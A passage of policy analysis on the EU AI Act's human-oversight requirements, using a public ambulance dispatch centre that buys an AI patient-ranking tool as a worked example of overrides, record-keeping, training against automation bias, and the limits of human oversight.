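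A system already on the market on the relevant start date is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption applies to a type and model, so it also covers copies sold after the start date. A public dispatch centre could therefore install a 2027 model in 2029 and use it without the Article 14 safeguards until as late as August 2030. It is uncertain whether retraining a model, as the Swedish researchers did, would count as a significant design change.

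Since February 2025, a weaker duty has required organisations that use AI to address their staff's AI literacy. The July 2026 amendments reduced this duty, so organisations now only have to take measures that support AI literacy and don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

Official guidance on oversight is still limited. The Commission's draft guidelines explain which systems are high-risk but not how to supervise them. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected the final version by the end of 2026 (*Draft high risk guidelines*). The Commission must also issue guidelines on the duties themselves. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published a guide to Article 14 (*Human oversight guideline*). The technical standards that should help makers comply remain contentious, and in November the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how they are being written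 (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### A centre that buys a ranking tool

Suppose a public dispatch centre buys a newly released program in spring 2028 that ranks waiting patients by risk, much like the one in the Swedish trial, and isn't a medical device. The program is high-risk, so the centre first checks that it is in the EU database and informs its staff. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular screen or number of training hours, but the following arrangements would be a reasonable way to comply.

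The screen marks the highest-ranked patient and shows how often recommendations with that level of confidence have been right. It also lists factors left out of the ranking, such as travel distance or whether a patient is lying outdoors in the cold. Choosing another patient takes no more clicks than accepting the recommendation. If somebody turns off the ranking, the screen returns to an ordinary queue sorted by priority and waiting time.

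Dispatchers train on past cases, some with a wrong ranking and others with a correct ranking that looks odd. This teaches them about automation bias without encouraging them to distrust the program in general.

A written rule lets the dispatcher choose another patient without asking first, and lets the shift manager switch the program off for the whole room. Requiring a supervisor to approve every override might also be lawful if the supervisor were assigned oversight. But it would discourage good overrides as well as bad ones, and wouldn't work whenever the supervisor was busy.

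For each decision, the centre records the ranking, the program's version, the patient chosen and the time. It should also record a short reason for any override and, later, add the crew's measurements, though Article 26 doesn't expressly require either. It should keep these records for much longer than six months, if data protection law permits. At the Swedish trial's pace and override rate, six months of records would include only about 31 overrides, far too few to show whether overriding helped.

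### Whether required oversight works

Article 14 relies on people to catch at least some of the software's mistakes, but in experiments doctors and pilots often followed advice they had the information to reject. The Act only requires the maker to make it possible for people to be aware of this automation bias, and they can know about it and still give in to it. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economic researcher Johannes Walter complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". He argues that people don't always judge an AI's decisions well, partly because they can't always tell how it reached them.

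Requiring human oversight could even do harm if the oversight works badly. A service might accept a weaker program because it expects dispatchers to correct the errors, then blame a dispatcher for missing one that almost anyone would have missed.

Compliance is also difficult to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that an override button works without learning whether dispatchers press it at the right moments. Testing this would require giving dispatchers simulated calls with both right and wrong recommendations and counting how many of each they rejected.

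Defenders of the duty can reply that catching individual errors is only part of its purpose. Article 14 aims oversight particularly at risks that remain after the maker has met the Act's other requirements, so it supplements those requirements and doesn't excuse a bad program. The authority to override also makes somebody answerable for the decision. And a shift manager who hears from crew after crew that they have gone to the wrong address can conclude that the system is failing and stop it, without knowing which of its next recommendations will be wrong.

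This reply is convincing about stopping a failing system, but less so about responsibility. It is fair to hold a dispatcher responsible for a decision only if she had the time and information to make a different one. When software sends an ambulance before she can react, most of the responsibility for a wrong choice should stay with the maker and the service. The same is true when a service leaves one dispatcher with so many calls that she can't check anything. The service's duty to give overseers the "necessary support" arguably includes providing enough colleagues.

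The doubts about error-catching therefore don't justify abolishing the override duty, but they do mean that regulators shouldn't rely on it. Regulators should judge a program by its accuracy without human help, unless its maker has shown in tests that dispatchers improve on that accuracy. They could also use the maker's instructions, which Article 26 obliges the service to follow when it monitors the software. If those instructions required the service to compare overrides with patients' outcomes regularly, it would be legally bound to do so.
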